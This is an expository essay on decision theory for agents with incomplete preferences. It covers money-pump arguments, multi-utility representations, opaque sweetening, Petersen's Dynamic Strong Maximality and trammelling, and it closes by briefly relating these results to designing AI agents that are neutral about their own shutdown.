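The agent that accepts separability pays at the first offer, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. If the gaps in its preferences are wide enough, Gustafsson can chain copies of the pump together until the first payment is ruinous.

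The two agents differ at the fourth offer, and their other differences follow from that one. An agent that can count on refusing B− because it has already turned down B risks nothing by reaching the fourth offer, so precaution gives it no reason to stop at the third. Gustafsson discusses a closely related objection, that an agent certain it will break ties safely would seem to need no precaution. He grants that his argument would fail if departing from the tie-breaking rule at the later node were irrational. But he rejects that suggestion because it contradicts separability, which he defends as part of his case against resolute choice.

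So the case for completeness is only as strong as the case for separability, and separability is harder to defend here than it is for cyclic preferences. Honouring a sunk cost looks foolish when someone sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, since they would rather spend the evening elsewhere. The agent that refuses B− gives up nothing it would rather have, since it has no preference between B− and A. It relies on its past choices only when its preferences don't decide the matter. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, has to refuse C at the last offer even though it prefers C to what it has.

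Gustafsson's principle still applies to both agents, because he holds that only preferences between the remaining options should guide a choice. On that view, the agent has no better reason to keep A than to take B−. Many people will find this hard to accept when the agent has just turned down B, which is better than B−.

### What a forecast about AI would need

Even if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent ignores the options it has turned down, it doesn't follow that capable AI systems will have complete preferences. As with resolute choice, a rule can prevent the loss even if it is irrational. A machine can easily store the options it has turned down and consult the list whenever its preferences leave a choice open. To predict complete preferences from the money pump, one would have to show that capable agents will not do this.

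Thornley argues that agents with incomplete preferences have good reason to follow the policy, because it never requires them to act against a preference and protects them from every money pump for completeness. For the forecast, it is enough that agents can follow the policy and nothing pushes them away from it.

The coin-tossing agent ends with A− a quarter of the time, so a training process that penalized dominated outcomes would tend to change it. Training might fill the gap in the agent's preferences, for instance by making it prefer A to B. It might instead leave the gap and teach the agent never to take A− after giving up A. Either change would eliminate the loss, so the money pump gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

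An agent that keeps no record of its earlier choices cannot follow Thornley's policy, so the money pump gives a somewhat better reason to expect the gaps in its preferences to close. The policy removes one reason to think that a capable AI won't have such gaps, but it gives no positive reason to expect them.

### Why the pumps rule out cycles but not intransitivity

If money pumps do not establish completeness, they also establish less about the other axioms. The upfront pump in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) is unaffected, because it relies only on the strict preferences in a cycle. But it does not cover agents who violate transitivity without having a cycle.

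An agent that prefers A to B and B to C violates transitivity if it doesn't prefer A to C. If its preferences are complete, it can do this in only two ways, and Gustafsson has an argument against each. If it prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle and the upfront pump applies. If it is indifferent between A and C, he turns the indifference into a cycle. Since the agent prefers A to B, there is some A−, slightly worse than A, that it still prefers to B. Since it is indifferent between A and C, it prefers C to A−. It therefore prefers B to C, C to A−, and A− to B.

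Incomplete preferences allow a third possibility, a gap between A and C, for which this argument fails. The gap can remain when A is slightly soured to A−, so the agent need not prefer C to A−, and no cycle appears. The upfront pump also fails. Its last offer is a choice between A and C, and an agent that doesn't prefer C need not give up A. The cyclic agent paid because it reasoned backward from the fact that it would take C at that point. Gustafsson therefore argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete.

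Without completeness, Gustafsson can still defend a condition slightly stronger than the absence of strict cycles. The condition is that if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, it does not strictly prefer the last option to the first. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura claimed in 2005 that this condition is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Gustafsson disagrees, citing his pumps against incompleteness and against violations of independence. Someone who rejects the pump against incompleteness because it relies on separability can cite only the pumps against violations of independence.

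Ruling out cyclic preferences constrains an agent much less than requiring transitive ones. If an agent trades C for B and then B for A, preferring what it gets each time, transitivity requires it to prefer A to C as well. An agent whose preferences are only free of cycles could make the same trades and have no preference between A and C.

Even adding transitivity would not produce a utility function. The agent's preferences among the egg with the dollar, the egg alone and the album are transitive, but they are consistent with three rankings, with the album at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Each of these ranks the album against the other two options, which the agent does not do.

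Ryan Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys what he calls the Never Worse Principle. The principle forbids an agent to prefer one option to another that never does worse. Doody accepts that such agents can be money-pumped for their incomplete preferences, but he considers the money-pump argument for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness.

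If Doody is right, this also affects Thornley's defence, because his proof that the policy never requires acting against a preference assumes that strict preference is transitive.

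## How do agents with incomplete preferences choose under risk?

In the money pumps for completeness, the agent knows what each option will give it, but most real choices are between gambles. An agent with preferential gaps has no single utility function for evaluating gambles. If it satisfies the other axioms, though, a set of utility functions can represent its preferences. The agent then prefers one gamble to another only if no function in the set gives the second gamble a higher expected utility.

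### Many utility functions instead of one

Formally, there is a nonempty set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if EU_u(X) ≥ EU_u(Y) for every u in U,

where EU_u(X) is the expected utility of X according to u. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if every function gives X at least as high an expectation and at least one gives it a higher one. It has a preferential gap if one function puts X higher and another puts Y higher. With only one function in the set, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

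Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Let A be the egg and B the album, and let A+ and B+ be the same items, each with a dollar added.

| Utility function | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 10.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| u₂ | 4 | 4.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

An extra dollar is an improvement under both functions. The egg is better than the album under u₁ and worse under u₂, and a dollar is too little to change either ranking. If every further dollar is also worth 0.1, the album with sixty dollars is exactly as good as the egg under u₁ and far better under u₂.

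Preferences of this form satisfy independence because mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, at the same probability p, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p. For every utility function in the set, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign.

It is harder to show that the axioms guarantee such a set. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to agents who cannot compare every pair of options. He kept independence and assumed only a weak form of continuity: if every mixture of X and Y is better than Z, however small the share of X, then Z is not better than Y. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, and that a stronger continuity assumption would repair it.

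Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences satisfying the remaining standard axioms can be represented by a set of utility functions, provided that the possible prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes meets this condition. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, examined how far the result extends. When there are finitely many outcomes, transitivity, independence and a continuity condition slightly stronger than Aumann's are enough. Independence here must cover weak preference and hold in both directions, so that X ≽ Y exactly when the mixture containing X is at least as good as the one containing Y. In sufficiently large infinite settings, preferences can satisfy the same axioms even though no set of utility functions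 represents them.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, found that preferences that satisfy independence have a form of expected utility representation even without completeness, transitivity or continuity, as long as the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself.

### Imprecise beliefs

An agent can also have preference gaps because its beliefs are imprecise. A set of probabilities from 0.25 to 0.35, together with a utility function that counts money, represents the person who would buy a one-dollar election ticket at 25 cents and sell it at 35. A ticket bought for 30 cents loses five cents on average at the lowest probability and gains five at the highest, so the person has a gap between buying and not buying.

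In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) allows both beliefs and values to be imprecise. He assumes finitely many states and prizes, a best and a worst prize, transitivity, independence and continuity. These assumptions yield a set of functions, each giving every prize a number in every state. The number multiplies the state's probability by the prize's utility in that state. If an umbrella in the rain gets 0.2, rain could have a probability of 0.2 and the umbrella a utility of 1, or 0.4 and 0.5 respectively.

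To separate belief from value, theorists usually add the axiom that preferences among prizes do not depend on the state. When preferences are complete, this axiom splits the function that represents them into one probability distribution and one utility function. Nau shows that when preferences are incomplete, and so are represented by a set of functions, the axiom guarantees only that at least one function in the set splits this way. The agent's preferences reflect only what all the functions agree on, so a condition on the preferences need not hold for each function separately. Nau needs a stronger axiom to get a set made up entirely of probability-utility pairs. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, runs into the same difficulty when extending the theory to quantum measurements.

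### Opaque sweetening

Requiring all the functions to agree sometimes produces a preference where one might expect a gap. In the best-known case, from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010), an agent has the same pattern of preferences as the person with the egg and the album. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds A and which holds B. The agent sees someone add a dollar to the left box and can then choose either box.

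| Option | If the left box holds A | If the left box holds B | Expected utility, u₁ | Expected utility, u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ | B+ | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Right box | B | A | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Both functions favour the left box, so the agent must prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the agent has a preferential gap between the contents of the two boxes, so it would have no preference if it could look inside.

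Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe the puzzle as a conflict between two principles:

- Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance.
- Statewise maximality permits an agent not to prefer a gamble if there is no state in which it must prefer that gamble's outcome to the other's.

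Stochastic dominance requires the agent to choose the left box, which offers the same chances of the same items as the right box, with a dollar added to each. Statewise maximality permits the agent to have no preference between the boxes, because the agent need not prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. Expected utility also favors the left box for any set of utility functions that all value the dollar. But stochastic dominance does not depend on expected utilities. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader defends it independently of them for outcomes that cannot be compared.

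### The case for permitting either box

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014) that the agent may take the right box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any option whose result in every state is no worse than that of any alternative. They present it as a modest extension of ordinary dominance reasoning, and much of their case consists of replies to Hare's arguments for the left box.

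One of those arguments is that the dollar counts in favour of the left box and nothing counts in favour of the right. Bales and colleagues reply with a case in which a charity helps someone who has lost all their clothes in a fire. A coin toss determines which of two boxes gets a voucher for suits and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. One box also gets a dollar. If the casual voucher lands in the box without the dollar, the charity adds a suit to both boxes. The best result by far is a suit and the casual voucher, and only the box without the dollar can contain both. But the boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, so counting the items one by one favours the box with the dollar.

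The example shows that the agent should evaluate whole outcomes rather than their parts. This is not an objection to stochastic dominance, because the principle compares whole outcomes. Given the preferences that Bales and colleagues describe, stochastic dominance implies that the agent should choose the box without the dollar.

Hare's other argument compares the puzzle with a simpler choice between a closed box and the same box plus a dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar. Each outcome has the same chance as in the two-box puzzle, so if only chances matter, the agent should take the left box there too. Bales and colleagues answer that in the simpler case the dollar makes the agent better off in every state, whatever the odds. Suppose a die determines the contents, so that one item has a probability of 1/6 and the other 5/6. The agent should still take the dollar in the simpler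 case, but is no longer required to take the left box in the two-box puzzle.

With the utilities in the table, the agent must take the left box only if the probability that it holds A is between about 49.2% and 50.8%. This range widens as the sweetener grows. With ten dollars in the box, it runs from about 42% to 58%, and with sixty it covers every probability, because sixty dollars offsets the full difference in utility between the items. This sensitivity to the odds is what we would expect if the agent were weighing the money against the risk of getting the item that a given utility function ranks lower.

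### The argument from swapping outcomes

Hare also offers an argument for permitting either box. The agent knows it would have no preference if it were fully informed, and it seems reasonable to defer to its better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson respond that such deference fails in other cases. Suppose one gamble yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows it will prefer one of them once it learns how the coin landed, but for now it should be indifferent. Deferring to a future lack of preference therefore needs a special justification.

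They also reject a stronger principle, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is better in some state and worse in none. Consider three equally likely states. One gamble gives A+, B and A in those states, another gives A, A+ and B, and a third gives B, A and A+. The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in one state, and the agent has a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other two. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first. An agent who followed the principle would therefore have cyclic preferences, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same items.

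One argument for the left box uses a third option, which pays the same item as the left box but without the extra dollar. The left box is better than this option however the coin lands. The third option differs from the right box only in which item comes with which result of the coin toss. If the agent is indifferent to that swap, transitivity requires it to prefer the left box to the right.

A defender of statewise maximality will deny that the agent must be indifferent, because the swap involves two items it cannot compare. Francis and Gustafsson therefore derive the indifference from swaps between items that it can compare. Let C be something worse than both A and B in every respect, such as poison. The agent should not care which side of a fair coin pays A and which pays C, and the same goes for B and C. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

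| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each gamble after the first comes from the one above by swapping C with A or B between two states, so the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between G₁ and G₄. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence, states in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the preference between them. Both G₁ and G₄ give C in state 3, so the agent must be indifferent to swapping A and B in the remaining states.

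Anyone who wants to permit the right box must therefore give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or indifference to which side of a coin yields a good item and which a bad one. For an agent that satisfies independence and transitivity, the argument is hard to resist. Someone who already rejects the sure-thing principle, for example because of Allais's choices, can avoid its conclusion.

### Preferring a gamble to something no worse than its prizes

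A stranger result of keeping independence is that an agent can have to prefer a gamble to an item even though it prefers neither of the gamble's prizes to that item. If a third item, D, replaces the poison and is worth 6 according to both u₁ and u₂, the agent has a gap between D and A, and another between D and B. But a coin flip between A and B is worth 7 according to both functions, so the agent must prefer the flip to D.

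*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) develops this into a puzzle about Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She is offered a gamble on a fair coin. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither result to what she has now. But if a matchstick is worth a and a marble is worth b, the gamble's expected value is (4a − 2b)/2 + (4b − 2a)/2 = a + b. This is positive whenever a and b are positive, so Mira must prefer to play.

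Lederman derives this conclusion from independence without assuming a set of utility functions. His only other assumptions are that Mira values each item linearly and is risk-neutral when just one of them is at stake. The conclusion violates what he calls Negative Dominance, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. He finds the violation hard to explain, since Mira does not care about gambling for its own sake and will never receive the average result.

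Francis and Gustafsson find it quite ordinary to prefer a certain option to a gamble without being able to rank that option against either of the gamble's possible results. For example, someone might choose a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation over an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The certain job offers more money and more vacation than the gamble does on average. This seems a good enough explanation of the preference, because it refers only to money and vacation, which the person cares about.

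Lederman also explores a theory that gives up independence and keeps Negative Dominance, but he is not sure it is right. His *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with independence if the set of utility functions is enlarged to include every function that never falls as either quantity rises. One of these functions assigns 1 to any holdings with at least as much of both items as Mira has now, and 0 to all others. According to this function, she should not play. But an agent with a set this large has very few preferences between gambles.

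His puzzle also creates a problem for Competitiveness. Compare a coin flip that wins or loses four matchsticks with one that wins four marbles or loses two. The matchstick flip is worth nothing on average and the marble flip is worth one marble, so Mira should prefer the marble flip. But if both flips use the same coin and win on the same side, she has a gap between their results whichever way the coin lands, and Competitiveness permits her to choose either flip. The principle therefore conflicts with the usual way of valuing gambles even when each gamble involves only one kind of good.

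### How much freedom the gaps leave

An agent without a single utility function can still be constrained much as an expected utility maximizer is. Suppose it has finitely many utility functions, can randomize among the options on offer, and never picks a lottery when it prefers another that is available. Then whatever it picks is best according to some weighted average of its functions. This follows from the geometry behind the complete class theorem, with utility functions in place of states. With A, B and D on offer, the agent will not choose D, because it prefers the coin flip between A and B. A, B and every mixture of them are best according to the equally weighted average, which values A and B at 7 and D at 6.

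In any single choice of this kind, the agent does what some expected utility maximizer would do. The gaps in its preferences show only across multiple choices. For instance, it might take A when it could have had B+, and on another occasion take B when it could have had A+. No single utility function is consistent with both choices.

When the agent cannot randomize, the choice rule matters more. Hare leans towards prospectism, which permits an option only if it maximizes expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. This rules out D. A more lenient rule permits any option unless the agent prefers an alternative to it, so it allows D. Lederman finds it implausible that an agent may choose an option over either of two others alone, but not when all three are available.

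All these rules apply to one choice at a time. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle from Brian Hedden in which someone puts fifty dollars in a box with safari tickets on Monday, then takes a box with scuba tickets on Tuesday. Neither choice goes against the person's preferences, but the person could have had both the scuba holiday and the money.

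## Do rules that block the money pumps leave the preferences incomplete?

Hedden's puzzle arises because a rule for single choices does not connect Monday's decision to Tuesday's. Thornley's policy blocks the money pumps for completeness by connecting the two decisions, but it also makes the agent more predictable. An agent that has given up the egg and dollar for the album will refuse the egg alone every time, as if it preferred the album. If rules like this work by filling in missing preferences, an agent can avoid the money pumps only by coming to behave like the expected utility maximizer that the coherence argument predicts.

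Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves, under fairly general conditions, that a particular choice rule keeps agents with incomplete preferences away from dominated plans. It also claims that following the rule does not complete the agent's preferences. That claim rests partly on an informal argument, which Wentworth disputes.

### Suzumura consistency and strong maximality

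Thornley's proof that his policy never requires acting against a preference assumes that strict preference is transitive. Most of Petersen's results need only a weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one:

If X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≽ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

This is the condition Gustafsson can still defend without assuming completeness. An agent satisfies it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all the preferences and ties the agent already has.

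The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency of incomplete preferences. He imagines a teacher who knows three students' marks only to within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley sees nothing irrational in leaving them unranked.

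Now suppose the teacher must give one of the three a prize. The usual rule for incomplete preferences, maximality, permits any option unless the agent prefers an available alternative to it, so the teacher may choose Ann or Carol. Bradley finds this odd, because Carol ties with Bob, whom the rule excludes. His own rule, strong maximality, first eliminates every option to which the agent prefers another, then every option that ties with an eliminated one, and so on until it can eliminate no more. Here it leaves only Ann. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. When preferences are transitive, as they are for the egg and the album, the two rules permit the same choices.

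### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen adapts strong maximality to sequences of choices by adding a tie-breaker that looks back. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at a choice node if it meets two conditions:

1. It is strongly maximal among the plans still available at that node.
2. No other plan that meets condition 1 was acceptable at the start when this one was not.

In the single-souring pump, keeping A (the egg with a dollar) and stopping at B (the album) are both acceptable at the start. Going on to A− is not, because the agent could keep A, which it prefers. If the agent swaps A for B, it faces a choice between B and A−. Both meet condition 1, since the agent has no preference between them. But only B was acceptable at the start, so condition 2 excludes A− and the agent keeps the album.

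The rule also handles the single-sweetening pump, where the agent starts with A and can reach A+ only through B. The agent prefers A+ to A, so it must make the first swap rather than keep A. It may then stop at B or go on to A+.

The agent uses condition 2 only to choose between plans that its present preferences leave open, so Petersen's rule never makes it act against a preference. Thornley's policy leaves the agent with intransitive preferences with Z, although it prefers Y. Petersen's rule lets even that agent take Y, because Z already fails condition 1.

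Like Thornley's policy, however, the rule gives up separability, since whether the agent may take A− depends on whether it used to have A.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, and opportunistic if non-forcing pumps fail too. He leaves open how a rational agent should connect its choices over time and gives separate results for each approach.

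| How the agent chooses | With no chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, strong maximality | Safe from forcing pumps, but not from non-forcing ones | No result |
| Naive, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Never ends up with a dominated outcome | Stays consistent if chances don't depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated, strong maximality | May end up with a dominated outcome | No guarantee |
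| Sophisticated, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Never ends up with a dominated outcome | Stays consistent even if chances depend on later plans |

A myopic agent is safe from forcing pumps because a forced loss would require a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. It can still move from A to B to A−, because its preferences permit each step.

Petersen shows that, for a naive agent that knows the tree, a plan is acceptable at the start if and only if the rest of it is acceptable at every later point on its path. Removing options never makes a strongly maximal plan unacceptable, so the plan the agent is following continues to meet condition 1. It also meets condition 2, because it was acceptable at the start. Any plan that was unacceptable at the start now has an acceptable alternative, so it fails condition 2. The agent can therefore reconsider at every node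 without being led into a loss.

When the tree includes chance events, the result needs three further assumptions. The agent's preferences between plans must not change as it moves through the tree. It must value a plan by the probability-weighted average of what the plan leads to, calculated separately for each utility function in its set. The probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

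That last assumption fails in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in a glass box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave behind a thousand dollars lying next to the box. A naive agent plans to leave the thousand because this makes the million more likely, but once it sees the million, it prefers to take both. Agents with complete preferences also change their minds here, so incompleteness isn't the cause. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both, so it never adopts a plan it will abandon. It is therefore consistent, but it will probably find the box empty.

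Sophisticated choice is harder with incomplete preferences, because an agent cannot reason backward from a later choice that its preferences don't settle. Petersen borrows a solution from Rabinowicz, in which the agent works through the problem once for each way the open choice might go, then compares the results. With ordinary strong maximality, the agent can still take an option when it could have had one it prefers. Suppose it prefers A to C and C to B, but has a gap between A and B. It can take B now, or go on and choose between A and C. Reasoning backward, it rules out C because it would take A over C. It then compares B only with A, so it may take B, even though it prefers C to B and could have had C.

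Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this by requiring the agent to also consider how the plans compared when all of them were available. Among A, B and C, only A is acceptable, so the agent continues and takes A. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, since an agent that picks an undominated plan and sticks to it obviously never carries out a dominated one.

These results refute the claim that incomplete preferences make dominated plans unavoidable. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, considers only transitive preferences and characterizes the most permissive choice rule of this kind.

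### Does the agent now prefer B to A−?

Trammelling occurs when avoiding dominated plans makes an agent with incomplete preferences behave as if its preferences were complete. The single-souring pump seems to be an example. Offered only B and A−, the agent might take either, but after giving up A it always takes B. If the agent faces enough such situations over a long life, its history might determine every choice that its preferences leave open.

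Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not complete the preferences. They use Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. At the start, the preferences permit A or B and require neither. They never permit A−, because A is available. When the agent later refuses A−, it is only carrying out a plan that its preferences already permitted, and they require nothing new.

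They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay, since it picked the direction arbitrarily.

An agent might reach the end of the tree and then face a new choice. Petersen and Chen reply that this choice just continues the tree. If the agent thought this choice was possible, its original plan already specified what to do, since a plan covers every contingency. So the agent's permitted plans stay the same, whatever it does.

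### Choices the agent did not foresee

This argument does not work for choices the agent had given no probability, because its plan did not cover them. Petersen has theorems for these cases, but only for trees without chance events.

No trammelling occurs if the surprise adds no new outcomes. Suppose the agent chooses A from A, B and A−, and then discovers that it can still exchange A for B. It may keep A or switch to B, just as it could have chosen either at the start.

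Suppose the agent can choose between A and B and takes B, believing that the choice is final, but then gets an unexpected offer of A−. Under an extended version of the rule, it must judge the new options against everything that was ever available, so it must refuse A−. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, because the agent faced two separate decisions and its preferences left both open. Yet he denies that any trammelling occurs in the single-souring pump, where the agent behaves in exactly the same way and the only difference is that it expects the offer.

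Surprises also restore the need for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to C and C to B, with a gap between A and B, might choose B over A and then learn that it can trade B for C. It now regrets passing up A, even though A was available when it chose B and nothing better than A has appeared since. Transitivity would have required it to prefer A to B.

Petersen shows that the trammelling is limited when preferences are transitive. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and no two in different classes. Its choice then always stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because the best outcome in each class is not worse than anything the agent could have turned down. For example, if outcomes are amounts of money in currencies that the agent can never compare, it can still choose the largest amount in any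 of the currencies.

This guarantee is limited because it covers only the pair at the top. If two classes each contain a hundred outcomes, all strictly ranked within their class, there are 10,000 pairs with one outcome from each class. The agent may never be offered the top pair, and its past choices could settle many of the others.

The division into classes is also a strong assumption, and the owner of the egg and the album doesn't satisfy it. With the utilities in the previous section, the person prefers the album with sixty dollars to the egg, and can also compare the album with sixty dollars to the album alone. All three items would therefore have to be in the same class, but the person can't compare the egg with the album. The bound applies only to options that would remain incomparable however much either one was sweetened.

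### The case for completing the preferences in advance

Wentworth once thought that a system with incomplete preferences need not waste anything. Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a system has a reason to complete its preferences.

Their example is two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and can each veto any exchange. Their utilities are as follows:

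| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John and David both give up these vetoes. The pair then acts on a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

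To see the gain, suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, they hold a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy. In the other, they hold anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni.

| Plan | Possible results, equally likely | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges (vetoes) | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both exchanges (contract) | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
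| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy for certain | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy at one half and replaces the chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni, so both gain. If the second situation has a probability of 3/4, David would lose from the contract because he would give up anchovy too often. Randomizing solves this, because if David waives his veto with a probability of only 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4 and pepperoni again replaces mushroom.

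Wentworth and Lorell claim that a trick like this works whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. If no such trio exists, the missing preferences behave like ties and a utility function can represent the system's preferences. They infer that only a utility maximizer's preferences are stable, since any other system could gain from a further contract.

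They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David look far ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is strange for a single agent, though it would fit a system whose designer or training process sets its preferences beforehand. John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no contract of this form that suits them both.

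Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule rather than from gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that rejects every dominated sequence of trades already makes the shift from mushroom to pepperoni, so a contract would add nothing. An agent too short-sighted to see the better sequence won't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change itself.

A far-sighted designer might still want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley showed that this does not always help. Suppose two single-sweetening pumps are equally likely. In one, the agent gets A+ only by first choosing B over A. In the other, it gets B+ only by first choosing A over B. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for any p. Giving the agent a preference between A and B helps only if one pump is more likely than the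 other.

Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees leave out most of what could happen. Thornley replied that an uncertain later offer just turns the earlier option into a lottery, which the agent can evaluate like any other. Petersen's theorems support Thornley, since they hold for trees of any size. Thornley also conceded that the agent may have no objection to filling in the gaps in its preferences, though nothing in those preferences pushes it to do so.

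### Permitted choices and actual choices

In the pizza example, Petersen's rule rejects the plan of refusing both exchanges, because accepting both is better for John and for David, and it permits the other three plans. But each of those three is what an agent with some complete ranking would do. Accepting only anchovy fits David's ranking, accepting only pepperoni fits John's, and accepting both fits the contract's.

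This is close to the objection Wentworth put to Petersen. On Wentworth's reading, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had the matching complete preferences. We may not know beforehand which complete preferences it will act on, but that does not mean there are none. In his words, the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling".

Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that chooses B when offered A, A+ and B might choose A+ if it faced the same options again, so it would be a mistake to say that it prefers B. He also challenged Wentworth to describe a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to what it already does, which Petersen's theorems seem to rule out. Another reader thought this missed the point, because the agent cannot gain from a commitment when its choice of plan already acts as one. In the single-sweetening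 pump, for instance, it has to swap A for B to keep A+ available, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen pointed out that it may still end with either A+ or B.

In an example from Petersen, an agent chooses first between an egg and an album plus a dollar, then between an egg plus a dollar and an album, and it keeps both items. It must not take the egg and then the album, because it could have had the same two items with two extra dollars. Three results remain acceptable: two eggs and a dollar, two albums and a dollar, or one of each and two dollars. If the values of the items and dollars add up, no utility function makes these three equally good. An egg and an album would have to be worth the same, and then the result with two dollars would be the best. The full list of permitted plans therefore does reveal a gap in the agent's preferences.

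However, anyone who watches the agent once sees only one of these plans, and each plan makes sense for someone with complete preferences, such as a person who loves eggs or one who loves albums. The rule forbids the only combination that no utility function could explain, A followed by B.

The same holds beyond this example, because the weighted-average result from the previous section applies to whole plans as well as to single choices, under the same conditions. Wentworth is therefore right about the agent's behaviour within a single tree that the agent foresees. We can see the gap only by comparing separate runs, since the agent may take A over B+ in one and B over A+ in another.

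To refute the claim that only utility maximizers avoid dominated plans, it is enough that the agent's preferences permit plans that no single utility function would rank equally. For predicting what a single long-lived agent will do, the plan it actually follows matters more than the plans its preferences permit, and that plan may look like an ordinary utility maximizer's.

Wentworth wanted an AI that neither causes nor prevents its own shutdown. He therefore wanted the gap in the agent's preferences between A and B to show in its behavior, so that it would refuse to pay to switch from either one to the other but would still pay to improve whichever it has. Petersen's rule does not guarantee this. An agent that holds A and can get B only at a small cost has no preference between A and B− (B minus that cost), so the rule allows it to pay. Petersen agreed that permitting several options is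 not enough for shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for that reason. He saw his results as grounds for optimism, but had not yet worked out how an agent following both his rule and those requirements would behave.

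## How does violating independence lead to a dominated plan?

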